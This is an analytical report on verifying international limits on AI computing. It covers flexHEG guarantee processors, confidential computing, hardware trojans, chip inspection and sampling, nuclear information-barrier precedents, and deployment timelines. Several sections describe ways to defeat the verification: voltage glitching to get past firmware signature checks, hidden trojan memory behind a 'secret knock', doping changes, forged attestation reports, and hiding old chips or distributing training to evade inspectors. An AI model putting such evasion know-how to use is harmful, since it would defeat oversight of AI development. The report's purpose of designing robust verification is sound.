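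Each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors. One of them, the GPU System Processor, has access to everything in the GPU. New firmware could give it some of the guarantee processor's tasks, and its position inside the chip would make it hard to tamper with. But the GPU accepts only firmware with the right signature, so Nvidia would have to help. An attacker may also be able to make a chip accept unauthorized firmware by disturbing the voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature.

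The designers consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to modify. It handles traffic between servers, can read GPU memory and often already has encryption circuits. Amazon's Nitro cards already serve as a security barrier between customers' virtual machines, and Amazon puts its own cards into Nvidia's rack systems. But this option becomes weaker as those racks grow, because the GPUs in a 72-GPU system can do a great deal of work over NVLink without sending traffic through a network card. The card would have to detect that work by reading memory.

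Full integration deals with this problem by moving the guarantee processor next to the calculations. A chipmaker could also include antifuses and surround the critical circuits with their own small enclosure that an attacker would probably need an ion beam to get through. Chipmakers would have to plan for this when designing a new generation of chips, and the module would not help with chips already installed.

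Petrie and colleagues expect the first systems to combine existing confidential computing with a custom network card that acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Locks, seals and cameras would provide much of the physical protection. If a sensor detected an intruder, the server could wipe its memory and the code it needs to start up. Their recommendations for immediate research include verification software for the enclaves in today's processors and GPUs. In 2024 they described flexHEG as an improved and extended form of confidential computing.

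Aarne and Petrie therefore disagree with Gloria Z and Harack less about where to begin than about how long states can rely on commercial parts. They doubt that these parts are good enough for a permanent treaty. Chip companies rush to release products before their competitors, and most buyers cannot judge how secure a chip is. The security features are also intertwined with the manufacturer's other secret technology, so a government could not easily require a different company to copy them. Aarne and Petrie would use a commercial system as a temporary standard while both sides review it and design a replacement.

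### Objections to the module

The most immediate objection is that a working prototype is far from a data center with 100,000 sealed modules. Petrie and colleagues accept that the proposal is technically ambitious and that strong physical security and verification software could take years to develop. But they argue that most of the components exist in some form, and that early versions would reveal faults before states had to depend on them. This is a reasonable case for building the module, but it does not establish how many chips a government would lose to false alarms, or whether the counting method works when thousands of chips fail and restart.

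The designers also do not expect the enclosure to keep every attacker out. Aarne and Petrie would keep a register of all modules and inspect a random selection for signs of tampering. Each module would record when it was switched on and off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps. Cameras would watch the installed machines. The verifier would still need access to the site, but dedicated hardware would reduce its dependence on guards and cameras, because a 15-minute gap in the camera footage would no longer be enough for an attack with cheap equipment.

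The guarantee processor also gives attackers a new target. It has access to everything the AI chip receives and produces, so a flaw in it could expose a company's models or let a rival sabotage the company's work. The designers mention that a saboteur could introduce small, hard-to-trace errors to slow a competitor's research, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. A compromised module could also do harm beyond its own chip, because each chip would save time by using the same encryption key for everyone it sends data to. An attacker who broke into one recipient could then read or imitate that sender's traffic.

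Petrie and colleagues reply that the processor should be as simple as possible, with a public design that anyone can search for flaws. Dalrymple points to HACMS, a US military research project from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can write software without exploitable bugs. The module would send nothing out without the owner's knowledge, and it could work in a building with no internet connection. It would also protect the owner against some existing threats, such as an employee trying to copy a model from the cables. These are good answers to the fear of accidental flaws, but weaker ones to the fear that one of the designing states might add a flaw on purpose.

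The most serious political objection is that a module able to enforce rules could give one state power over another's chips. If a chip needs a regular license to operate, whoever issues the licenses can shut it down. Aarne and Petrie would reduce this danger by letting any one of several major states issue the license, so a chip would stop working only if all of them withheld it. They also consider the opposite arrangement, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI hardware. They do not expect anyone to use this power often, but it would give a country that was falling behind a way to make the leader slow down or share its technology. A government that worries about a hidden shutdown switch in an H20 chip may object just as much to one that is officially disclosed.

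Aarne and Petrie also see a serious danger in enforcement. One state might secretly discover how to free its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign any change that would free its rivals' chips. They concede that this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to major states.

They therefore think that modules that only verify would probably make a treaty more stable. If one side caught the other cheating, it could abandon the limits at once, and the cheater would gain only a small lead. In their simple model of two rival blocs, both would stay in the treaty if breaking it first gave at most a 75% chance of winning the race, the race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and victory was worth only moderately more to them than the present balance of power. These inputs are guesses, and a government confident of winning would choose different ones.

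A module that only verifies does not need licenses, expiry dates or any means of destroying the AI chip. When it detects an intruder, it can erase its signing key and leave the chip working. The owner could keep using the chip but could no longer produce valid reports about it, so inspectors would know which machine to examine.

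## Whether rival states can trust a chip they design together

The flexHEG module is only as trustworthy as the guarantee processor inside it. Aarne and Petrie hope that rival states could come to trust this chip by designing it together or by reviewing a public design in detail. But a factory can make a chip that differs from the design both sides approved, and the difference may be very hard to find.

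### What joint design can settle

The people who draw up a chip design could sabotage it even if the design is published. Aarne and Petrie mention two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which some people suspect the National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses. In a joint project, each side would have to justify every choice it made. If nobody could explain why a choice was better than the alternatives, the other side could insist on a different one.

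Aarne and Petrie expect joint design to work better for the chip's logic and software than for its casing. Engineers can prove some properties of software and circuits mathematically, but the science of physical defenses is much less established.

Designers of equipment for nuclear treaties face a similar problem. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* describes a procedure for solving it, developed at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons lab. The two sides first write down everything the device should do. At each later stage, such as the circuit diagram or the layout, they check that the result does everything on the list and nothing else. Once they trust one stage, they use it as the reference for the next.

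Some of these comparisons are exact, such as checking that the program loaded on a device matches the approved file bit for bit. Others are harder because two circuits can look different and do the same job, so an inspector has to work out what each one does. Brotz warns that these harder comparisons leave some room for doubt and that many of the tools for them do not exist yet. Brotz would test a tool's reliability by giving it deliberately altered designs and counting how many it caught.

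Joint design therefore has an advantage. A state that receives a finished device from its rival can only compare it with the original list of functions, which Brotz considers harder and less certain. A state that took part in the design can check every step up to the final layout, but must then find out whether the factory followed it.

### How a factory could change the chip

Engineers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware trojan. The hardware designer Andrew Huang describes in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* how someone could add a few kilobytes of hidden memory to a small chip without making the chip larger. The extra power use would be too small to distinguish from normal manufacturing variation. The memory would stay off until the chip received a "secret knock", a particular sequence of numbers. If the knock consisted of four 32-bit numbers,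 a tester trying a billion sequences a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

Manufacturers "dope" silicon with traces of other elements, which determine how each transistor conducts. A factory could also create a trojan by changing the doping of a few transistors, altering their behavior without adding or moving any wires. Huang (2023) writes in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* that Becker proposed such trojans in a 2013 paper, and that most forms of inspection, including electron microscopy, would miss them. Cankaya cites these trojans as a reason to give up on mutually trusted processors.

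Huang is more hopeful, because Becker's examples involved circuits with no defenses against trojans. A designer could make the chip test itself and combine the results with data from its normal operation. A trojan would then need extra circuitry to fake the right answer, which would make it easier to see. Huang estimates that on a 28-nanometer chip, a test involving only a few bits of such data would force the trojan to cover several square microns. This is a rough calculation rather than an experiment, and a clever attacker might make the circuitry less visible by spreading it over the chip.

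### Why a full inspection destroys the chip

Checking a chip completely destroys it, so the inspected chip can't be installed afterward. Technicians remove the package, strip the silicon layer by layer, photograph each layer through a microscope and join the images into a mosaic. Software then traces the wires and connections, reconstructs the circuit and compares it with the approved design. Huang compares this method with several others.

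| Method | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | Individual transistors | Destroys the chip |
| Ordinary X-rays | The size of the silicon and the position of attached wires | Show little of the circuit |
| X-ray ptychography | The pattern of transistors, without damage | Needs an X-ray source the size of a building |
| Infrared photography | Memory blocks and other large structures in an installed chip | Cannot distinguish individual logic gates |

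With most of these methods, the inspector either examines a different chip from the one in use or sends the chip away to be examined. A chip sent to one of the world's few suitable X-ray sources could be swapped on the way back. Two governments could escort it both ways, but they could hardly do this for every chip in a large data center.

An inspector can use infrared photography to examine a chip on its board without transporting it, if the manufacturer left the back of the chip exposed. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometers, so the circuit is visible through the back. Ordinary camera sensors detect a little of this light once their infrared filter is removed. In Huang's sharpest image, each pixel covers about 1.1 microns. A logic gate made with 28-nanometer technology can be only 0.8 microns tall, which is too small for the image to resolve.

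Visual inspection can limit how much memory someone could hide in a chip. Huang tested this on the Baochip-1x, a 22-nanometer chip with a public design. An inspector can count the chip's memory blocks and the columns in each block, which rules out a secret block of several kilobytes. The individual rows are too small to see, so Huang concludes that someone with special access to the factory might be able to add a row, and that an attacker could hide a few dozen bytes at most.

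This is a great improvement for most users. Huang thinks such an attack would seldom be worth the effort, because the attacker would also have to hide the circuitry that uses the extra memory. But a government might make that effort. A 256-bit key takes only 32 bytes, so a few dozen bytes of extra memory could hold a copy of the key that signs a module's reports.

### What sampling can catch

If a full inspection destroys the chip, the two sides can inspect only some of their chips. Suppose someone has altered a share f of a large batch, and laboratories destroy n chips chosen at random. The chance that a single sampled chip is unaltered is 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

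1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the chips are altered and the laboratories destroy 300, the chance of detection is about 95%. If only 0.1% are altered, it falls to 26%.

| Share of chips altered | Chance of detection with 300 destroyed | Number to destroy for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

In Gloria Z's example, the prover hides 100 of a site's 10,000 AI chips. If each hidden chip needed an altered guarantee processor, the verifier could expect to discover the plot by destroying 300 guarantee processors, which would be affordable if they were separate from the AI chips. But if the 100 altered processors came from a batch of 100,000, they would make up only 0.1% of it. The more chips the treaty covers, the more processors the verifier has to destroy to find a plot of the same size.

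Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be less than 10%.

Sampling would almost never catch a single altered chip. In a batch of 100,000, a sample of 300 would have a 0.3% chance of including it, and inspectors would have to destroy 95,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding it. One altered chip would hardly affect the evidence about a whole data center, but it might be enough for a spy to steal a model.

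Aarne and Petrie would also distribute finished devices at random, so that an attacker could not choose where the altered ones went. This would hinder a prover who needed 100 altered chips in one building, but it would protect secrets much less well. If a spy altered ten chips and the factory split its output at random between two rivals, the intended victim would have a 99.9% chance of receiving at least one altered chip.

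The formula also assumes that the laboratory recognizes an altered chip when it sees one. If it does so with probability d, the chance of detection becomes

1 − (1 − d × f)^n.

If 1% of chips have been altered and inspectors test a random sample of 300, their chance of catching at least one altered chip is 95% if the test always detects the alteration, but 78% if it does so only half the time. If the test can't detect the alteration at all, which may be the case for a careful change in doping, no sample is large enough. A saboteur who controls the factory might therefore prefer to make an undetectable change to every chip rather than a detectable one to a few.

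### Supervising the factory

Since inspectors cannot check every chip afterwards, they would also have to watch the chips being made. Aarne and Petrie would put cameras and a representative of each major bloc in every factory involved, and would screen the staff for links to intelligence agencies. Some manufacturing machines could be locked to the approved design and would need an international official's permission to make anything else. An organization independent of the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, with chips assigned to laboratories at random. Intelligence agencies would be invited to try to sabotage the process and rewarded if they succeeded.

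To get an altered chip through, an attacker would have to tamper with the machines unnoticed, steer the chips to a corrupt laboratory and avoid the final sample. Aarne and Petrie think this would be extremely difficult even for a few chips, and that an attacker would probably look for a weakness elsewhere. They have not tested the scheme, and few of the rival states' inspectors would understand the process as well as the factory's own engineers.

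Supervision would restrict the choice of factory, though it need not make the chip slower. A company that makes chips for many customers could not easily lock its machines to one design or let foreign officials watch all its work. A separate production line with older equipment would be easier to supervise.

Another method, "split fab", has one factory make the transistors and another add the upper layers of wiring, so neither makes the whole circuit. A presentation on trusted microelectronics by NDIA (2017), the US defense industry association, lists it among the methods under evaluation. Rival states could each make one part, but the factory that made the transistors could still change their doping.

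### Older, simpler and more open chips

An older manufacturing process produces larger features, which are easier to inspect, and more countries have the equipment for it. Sandia National Laboratories used its own 350-nanometer process to make a security chip for nuclear command and control, and had working parts within 15 months of starting the design. This is a good precedent for speed, but only one government had to trust the chip.

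A chip with larger features has less computing power. If feature widths scale with the number in the process name, which is only roughly true, a circuit that covers 1 square millimeter at 22 nanometers would cover about 250 square millimeters at 350 nanometers. To keep the chip a normal size, a designer would have to leave out most of the circuit. Larger transistors also tend to switch more slowly and use more energy.

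Designers can also leave out functions the treaty does not need. An ordinary processor has many of these, and a trojan could hide in them. In *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (2023), a Sandia team chose a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) for this reason. An FPGA is a chip whose logic the user configures as a circuit. It has fewer unnecessary functions than a microprocessor, although the same circuit usually runs more slowly on it than on a custom chip.

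The user also has to trust the blank FPGA. *The Integrity of FPGA Designs* notes that checking the vendor's silicon involves the same difficulties as checking a custom chip. The title of another Sandia proposal, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, suggests a partial answer. If one side supplies the chip and the other supplies the program, neither controls the whole device.

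A small chip can sometimes check a larger one. I-Connect007's *Cybersecurity Researchers Design a Chip that Checks for Sabotage* describes a system in which a powerful chip from an untrusted factory attaches a mathematical proof to each result, and a simpler chip from a trusted factory only has to check the proofs. Producing the proofs takes extra computation, however, and for large AI models it still takes far too much.

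Both sides could also start from the open designs OpenTitan and Caliptra, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. These are roots of trust, so they could protect the module's identity and sign its reports, but they were not made to recheck AI calculations at high speed. That would need a larger processor, which inspectors would also have to check.

Huang designed the Baochip-1x for infrared inspection. It stores keys and passwords and can confirm a user's identity. Open Source For You's *Verifiable Silicon Debuts at Scale* describes it as the first production-ready chip made for non-destructive checking, and reports plans to put it in about 30,000 badges for the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2026. Giving the chip to thousands of hackers is a sensible way to find mistakes, but they are unlikely to have the means or the motive of a state that wants to sabotage a treaty.

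### What nuclear arms control achieved

Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on mutually trusted electronics since the late 1980s. A treaty that limited warheads might require inspectors to confirm that an object in a container was a real warhead. They could do this by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would also reveal secrets about its design. Researchers therefore proposed an information barrier, a device that analyzes the radiation and displays only "pass" or "fail".

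The barrier poses the same dilemma as a guarantee processor. The state that owns the warhead worries that the device will leak the measurements, while the inspectors worry about a hidden switch that makes it display "pass" for a fake. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the main attempts.

| System | Developers | Processing hardware |
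|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory, US | Intel 186 processor and an FPGA |
| AMS/IB | US researchers, for an initiative with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Five computers with Intel 386 and 486 processors |
| TRIS | Sandia National Laboratories, US | Two computers in a tamper-proof enclosure |
| UK–Norway barrier | Britain and Norway | 8-bit microcontroller at 16 MHz |
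| IBX II | Princeton University and the University of Hamburg | 1970s-design MOS 6502 processor at 1 MHz |

CIVET, AMS/IB and the British–Norwegian device check for agreed properties, such as the presence of plutonium. TRIS and IBX II compare the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as real. The comparison takes minutes rather than hours, but someone has to keep the secret recording safe.

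The developers usually set out to build simple devices but ended up with complicated ones. AMS/IB measured six properties, with four computers collecting data and a fifth combining them. Its successor ran on a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser conclude that after thirty years, no device had satisfied both the owner, who had to allow it near a classified object, and the inspectors, who needed high confidence in the result.

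Britain and Norway began their project in 2007, the first such effort to pair a nuclear-armed state with one that had no nuclear weapons. The first prototype detected cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for the material in a warhead, and the second was designed to measure the ratio of two kinds of plutonium. The partners published the software and most of the hardware design. The project showed that two countries could build a barrier together, but because Britain and Norway are allies, it did not show that rivals could.

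Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, developed a "trusted processor" for information barriers, and the Russian weapons institute VNIITF evaluated it and began developing one of its own. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) describes the Russian design. Its circuit boards had only two layers, so inspectors could follow every connection by eye. It had no operating system, and its programmers wrote in assembly language, in which each instruction corresponds directly to one the processor carries out. If anyone opened the case during a measurement, the device would erase its memory. It also waited a fixed time before displaying the result, because the length of the calculation might reveal something about the material.

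Kryukov and colleagues did not think these precautions made the chips trustworthy. They argued that full documentation would expose a hidden switch in the software but not in the hardware, because nobody could quickly confirm that the silicon matched the documents. They suggested buying common parts from different manufacturers on the open market, but conceded that this offered no guarantee either. They therefore put the processor in a shielded case to block any signal that would activate a hidden switch.

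The Princeton and Hamburg researchers looked for a chip that nobody could have sabotaged to deceive inspectors. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple IIe, because its designers could hardly have planned to subvert an inspection device that nobody had yet imagined. The chip has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have reconstructed its entire circuit from photographs and built working copies.

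IBX II's old 6502 processor was fast enough to record 262,144 radiation events, sort them into 12 energy ranges and compare the result with the reference recording in two to three minutes. The program took up about 4,000 bytes. In 300 test measurements, half with the right object and half with a slightly different one, the device clearly separated the two groups. The tests used weak laboratory sources rather than a warhead. Both sides would still have to confirm that the device's chip was a genuine old 6502, and Kütt and Glaser suggested comparing it with the known circuit by X-ray microscopy.

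Treaty inspectors have used much simpler equipment. Under New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, they could bring basic neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. They tested a counter by holding it near a known radioactive source, and hardly examined its software for tampering. A counter that shows whether neutrons are present reveals far less than a detailed measurement of a warhead, so the two sides could accept it without settling how to trust a device that takes such measurements.

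### How far the nuclear record supports Cankaya

Cankaya writes that researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear treaties and failed at anything more complex than extremely simple custom chips. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, also count 30 years of research, including work by two expert groups that the US government set up in 1999 and 2000.

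But Cankaya's exception for minimal chips is too generous. Kütt and Glaser report no case in which both sides accepted a barrier, however simple, for measurements on real warheads. The devices they review mostly used commercial processors or FPGAs, so they provide little evidence about minimal custom chips. Inspectors did accept simple counters, but for a less sensitive job.

Cankaya also quotes "one review" as saying that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics. The quotation appears to come from *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), which is a research article rather than a review. The article proposes a way to check warheads and protect their secrets without relying on electronics or software. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*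 (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated another non-electronic method for comparing two objects. These projects are good evidence that specialists doubted the electronics, though the researchers also had an interest in showing that a new approach was needed. The review by Kütt and Glaser supports Cankaya's general point better than the quotation does.

The failure may also be partly political. No treaty has required detailed measurements of warheads, so governments have been able to hold out for a perfectly secure barrier without risking an agreement.

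### What the lesson means for modules and enclaves

The nuclear record counts against both purpose-built hardware and commercial enclaves, but more heavily against the enclaves. Inspectors can compare an open module with its design, whereas Intel, AMD and Nvidia keep much of their chip designs secret, so a laboratory could take one of their chips apart and still not know which circuits belonged there. Commercial processors also contain many functions that a treaty does not need. Huang's *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* says that even the makers of dedicated security chips do nothing to help users inspect them. Kryukov and colleagues rejected ready-made computer boards for similar reasons and concluded that a trusted processor required specialized development.

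One advantage of commercial chips is that a manufacturer selling millions of identical parts cannot easily tell which ones will end up in a treaty device, which is why Kryukov and colleagues suggested buying on the open market. This argument is weaker for AI chips, because their makers deal directly with large customers and have designed some chips, such as the H20, for a particular country. Whatever the chip's origin, Brotz advises treating equipment as if the last party to have sole control of it had built it. By that standard, a commercial server that has been in the prover's data center should be treated as if the prover had built it.

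Old commercial AI chips cannot replace the 6502 either. Many were made before anyone had negotiated an AI treaty, but they already contained attestation keys that protected valuable secrets, so a government would have had good reasons to want a backdoor in them.

A different problem with the purpose-built module is that it would need much more computing power than anything the nuclear laboratories tried to make trustworthy. The Russian laboratory VNIITF wanted at least 100 million calculations a second. The guarantee processor that the flexHEG designers want would have about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power. Even the same share of an older H100 is about 10^13 simple operations a second, or 100,000 times VNIITF's figure. The two figures count different kinds of operations, and VNIITF asked only for what its measurements needed, so the comparison does not establish how powerful a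 chip can be before rival states can no longer trust it.

The 6502 would be far too slow for this work. Even if it completed one operation per clock cycle, it could encrypt only about 13 kilobytes a second at 75 operations per byte. It would need more than two years to encrypt the data that an H100's NVLink connections can carry in one second.

A shielded case would also protect a guarantee processor less than it protects an information barrier. An information barrier takes readings from a detector for a few minutes and then displays one word, while a guarantee processor constantly receives data, much of it chosen by the prover. If the chip contained a hidden switch, the prover could put the signal that triggers it in a training file, and shielding could not block it.

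A single failure of an information barrier may reveal a warhead's design or let a fake pass inspection, whereas a count of operations across a data center can remain useful even if a few guarantee processors have been altered. The nuclear experience is therefore a stronger warning about protecting secrets than about counting operations.

It also favors a separate guarantee processor over one built into the AI chip, even though the built-in kind is harder to bypass. A separate processor could be made with an older manufacturing process, while a built-in one would have circuits among the smallest that factories can make. Inspectors could also destroy hundreds of separate processors without losing any AI chips.

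## Time, cost and the chips already installed

Another advantage of a separate guarantee processor over a built-in one is that engineers could add it to machines already in use. Using a built-in processor means waiting for a new generation of chips, and then for that generation to replace the old one. Commercial enclaves involve the least waiting, because many data centers already have them.

### How long each route would take

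*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long governments would need to design and install a long list of verification methods. The two MIRI researchers assumed political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. They called their assumptions very optimistic and had low confidence in most of the figures. *Part II* of the flexHEG series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives separate estimates for adding a module to existing machines and for building it into new chips.

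| Source | Existing enclaves | Retrofitted device or enclosure | New mechanism in the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | 1–4 years | 2–5 years for flexHEG | 1–3 years for secure on-chip cryptography |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | Fast, but no figure | 2–4 years if integration is easy | 3.7–7.9 years |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Rapid on some leading chips | Perhaps several months | Several years |
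| Ansari, April 2026 | Needs more research for treaty use | No figure | 6 to more than 8 years |

These estimates measure different things. Scher and Thiergart count the time to design and install a method in an emergency, while the longest figures include the years it takes new chips to displace old ones. Harack and colleagues' "several months" refers to narrow devices outside the AI chip, which factories could make with older technology. They say the difficulty, cost and duration of a full network scheme are still unknown. Overall, they judge that nobody could verify rules on data-center computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

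Baker and colleagues add that the strongest network taps would be harder to retrofit because they need redesigned hardware around the chip. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need no new technology, so they could start first.

The table also contains fewer independent opinions than it appears to, because Aarne and Scher both co-wrote the Oxford report with Harack and others.

Scher and Thiergart thought that extending Nvidia's confidential computing beyond single chips might not be too difficult. Nvidia has since made that extension, which its customers wanted, well within their estimate of one to four years. They also doubted that the chips would withstand a determined attacker, and TEE.fail has since shown that forging reports is cheap.

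### Where the 3.7 to 7.9 years come from

Petrie and Aarne guess that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the module to all leading designs. They add an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation appears:

shortest time = 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years

longest time = 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years.

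The timeline starts when a manufacturer begins active work. Epoch AI's range is based on data about installed Nvidia chips, but the design time is a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that a major change takes about three years, which would make the total 5.7 to 6.9 years.

Ansari gives a similar range of "6 to 8+" years, but this is weak confirmation because it comes from an earlier report by Aarne and colleagues. They allowed 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment, a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

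Petrie and Aarne wanted modules in large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. They estimated that a manufacturer that started in January 2027 would finish between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Companies will therefore build most of those data centers without built-in modules.

### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Suppose that every new AI chip carries a module from a certain date, and that the world's total AI computing power grows by a factor g each year. If nobody retires any chips, the old stock stays the same size while the total grows to g^k times its original size after k years. The share of computing power with modules is then

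covered share = 1 − g^(−k).

If the total doubles every year, g is 2, and the modules cover 50% of the total after one year and 75% after two. Petrie and Aarne cite a faster rate from Epoch AI, which found that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips was doubling every 10 months as of early 2025. At that rate, g is 2^(12/10), or about 2.3. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this pace can continue past 2030, when AI would begin to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity, so the table also includes a slower rate.

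| Years after the first modules | Covered if g = 1.5 | Covered if g = 2 | Covered if g ≈ 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 56% | 75% | 81% |
| 3 | 70% | 88% | 92% |
| 4 | 80% | 94% | 96% |

The percentages are shares of computing power. Newer chips are faster, so the old ones would make up a larger share of the devices inspectors have to track.

It is also optimistic to assume that every new chip carries a module. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and a treaty might exempt them. Countries that cannot buy Nvidia's latest products may keep old chips longer or buy from other manufacturers. Two rivals could therefore reach 80% coverage years apart, and the first to reach it would reveal more about its own chips than it could learn about its rival's.

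### Why the old chips still matter

A treaty threshold is a fixed amount of computing, so the size of the old stock matters more than its share of the total. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose that 10 million chips without modules exist when the first modules appear, and that each performs 10^15 operations a second. After four years of growth at the measured rate, the old chips would supply less than 4% of all computing power. But a state that hid only 1% of them would have 100,000 chips. At full speed, these could perform 10^24 operations, MIRI's strict training threshold, in under three hours, and 10^26 in less than 12 days. At 40% of full speed, the larger run would take 29 days.

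Old chips also become more useful for cheating as training methods improve, because developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability. The chips don't have to be in one place, either. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such run, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier training, but a verifier could not assume that a few thousand old chips in a small building were harmless.

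The verifier would have to make sure that owners destroyed the old chips, put them in monitored storage or fitted them with modules. If inspectors retrofit a share r of the old stock, the formula becomes

covered share = 1 − (1 − r) × g^(−k).

With 80% of old chips retrofitted and g at 2.3, coverage would reach 96% two years after the first modules. With new chips alone, it would take four years. The old chips that weren't retrofitted would still number two million in the example, so the verifier would also need to know where they were. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register of chips and their locations in less than a year, provided owners reported honestly and inspectors could check.

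They also suggest that operators could keep using old chips without a module by dividing them into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text an AI service sends its users, but not the much larger volume of data needed for efficient training across groups. Inspectors would need access to the building, but not to the code. Ansari warns that such limits are becoming less effective as developers learn to train with less communication.

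### Price, speed and repairs

Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported the scheme. For a site with $5 billion of hardware, those increases would be $50–100 million, $250 million and $1 billion. These figures are not estimates of what a module would cost. Ansari's feasibility ratings leave out economic costs.

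Some features would need little money or little space on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of a few dozen servers that check chips' locations. Ansari also describes a design for off-switches inside the chip, with 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for defenses against an attacker who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage, so a secure version would probably take up more of the chip.

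The effect on speed is clearest for enclaves, which slowed Nvidia's test system by 1.0% to 7.5%. For a guarantee processor that handles all of a chip's traffic, Ansari considers the loss of performance an open engineering question. Petrie and Aarne say such a processor may need an upgrade whenever connections get faster, whereas a device that only takes measurements could stay in service longer.

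Repairs could cost more than either. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day if its rate per chip matched that of Meta's Llama 3 training run. Many interruptions require someone to open a server, and under a treaty an inspector might have to be present each time. Petrie and Aarne want researchers to find out how often AI chips need maintenance, and how far operators could reduce it, before anyone chooses an enclosure.

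### Funding and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne propose a $10–100 million development program with four projects: an enclosure, a guarantee processor, a method for recording workloads, and software that checks the records. Their staffing estimates for the four projects total 52 to 92 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts and testing them in a data center.

IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a three-year program costing about $30 million. The proposal is a funding request from a flexHEG author, so it does not independently confirm the estimate. The money would pay for a prototype that works in a realistic setting, after which industry would take over. IFP argues that companies will not build the technology in time on their own, because none has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives.

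Existing work is on a smaller scale. ARIA paid for the flexHEG reports, and one early prototype monitors a chip's power use in fine detail. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on data-center verification as a small group. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) concludes that the tools are still not ready to deploy. David is not an expert and used AI agents for much of the research, but the conclusion agrees with the technical reports.

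David therefore concludes that if governments agreed today to stop training new models, they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would then allow the data centers to reopen. The proposed research budgets look small compared with the cost of idle hardware. If $5 billion of hardware loses its value evenly over four years, each idle month wastes about $104 million, slightly more than the upper end of Petrie and Aarne's budget.

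### The mechanisms a treaty needs are the least mature

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI, ranging from some that governments or companies could use now to others that are only concepts. The ratings use technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system in regular use.

| Rating | Readiness level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 7–9 | Cloud billing records, site inspections, export controls |
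| Near-term | 4–6 | Chip registers, software location checks |
| Requires research and development | 2–3 | On-chip operation counts, flexHEG, off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | Several governments jointly approving each training run |

Ansari then asked which mechanisms suit domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a multilateral treaty and voluntary industry action. Domestic regulators can do much of their work with existing tools. For a multilateral treaty, Ansari identified six core mechanisms. Four still require research: on-chip operation counts, proofs of how a developer trained a model, flexHEG and hardware off-switches. Governments can use the other two, site inspections and controls on chipmaking equipment, now or soon.

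The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and they take the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The enclave rating is partly out of date because it relies on a 2024 report from before GPU enclaves could work together. IFP's flexHEG proposal aims for level 5 or 6, which would move flexHEG up one category if the program succeeded.

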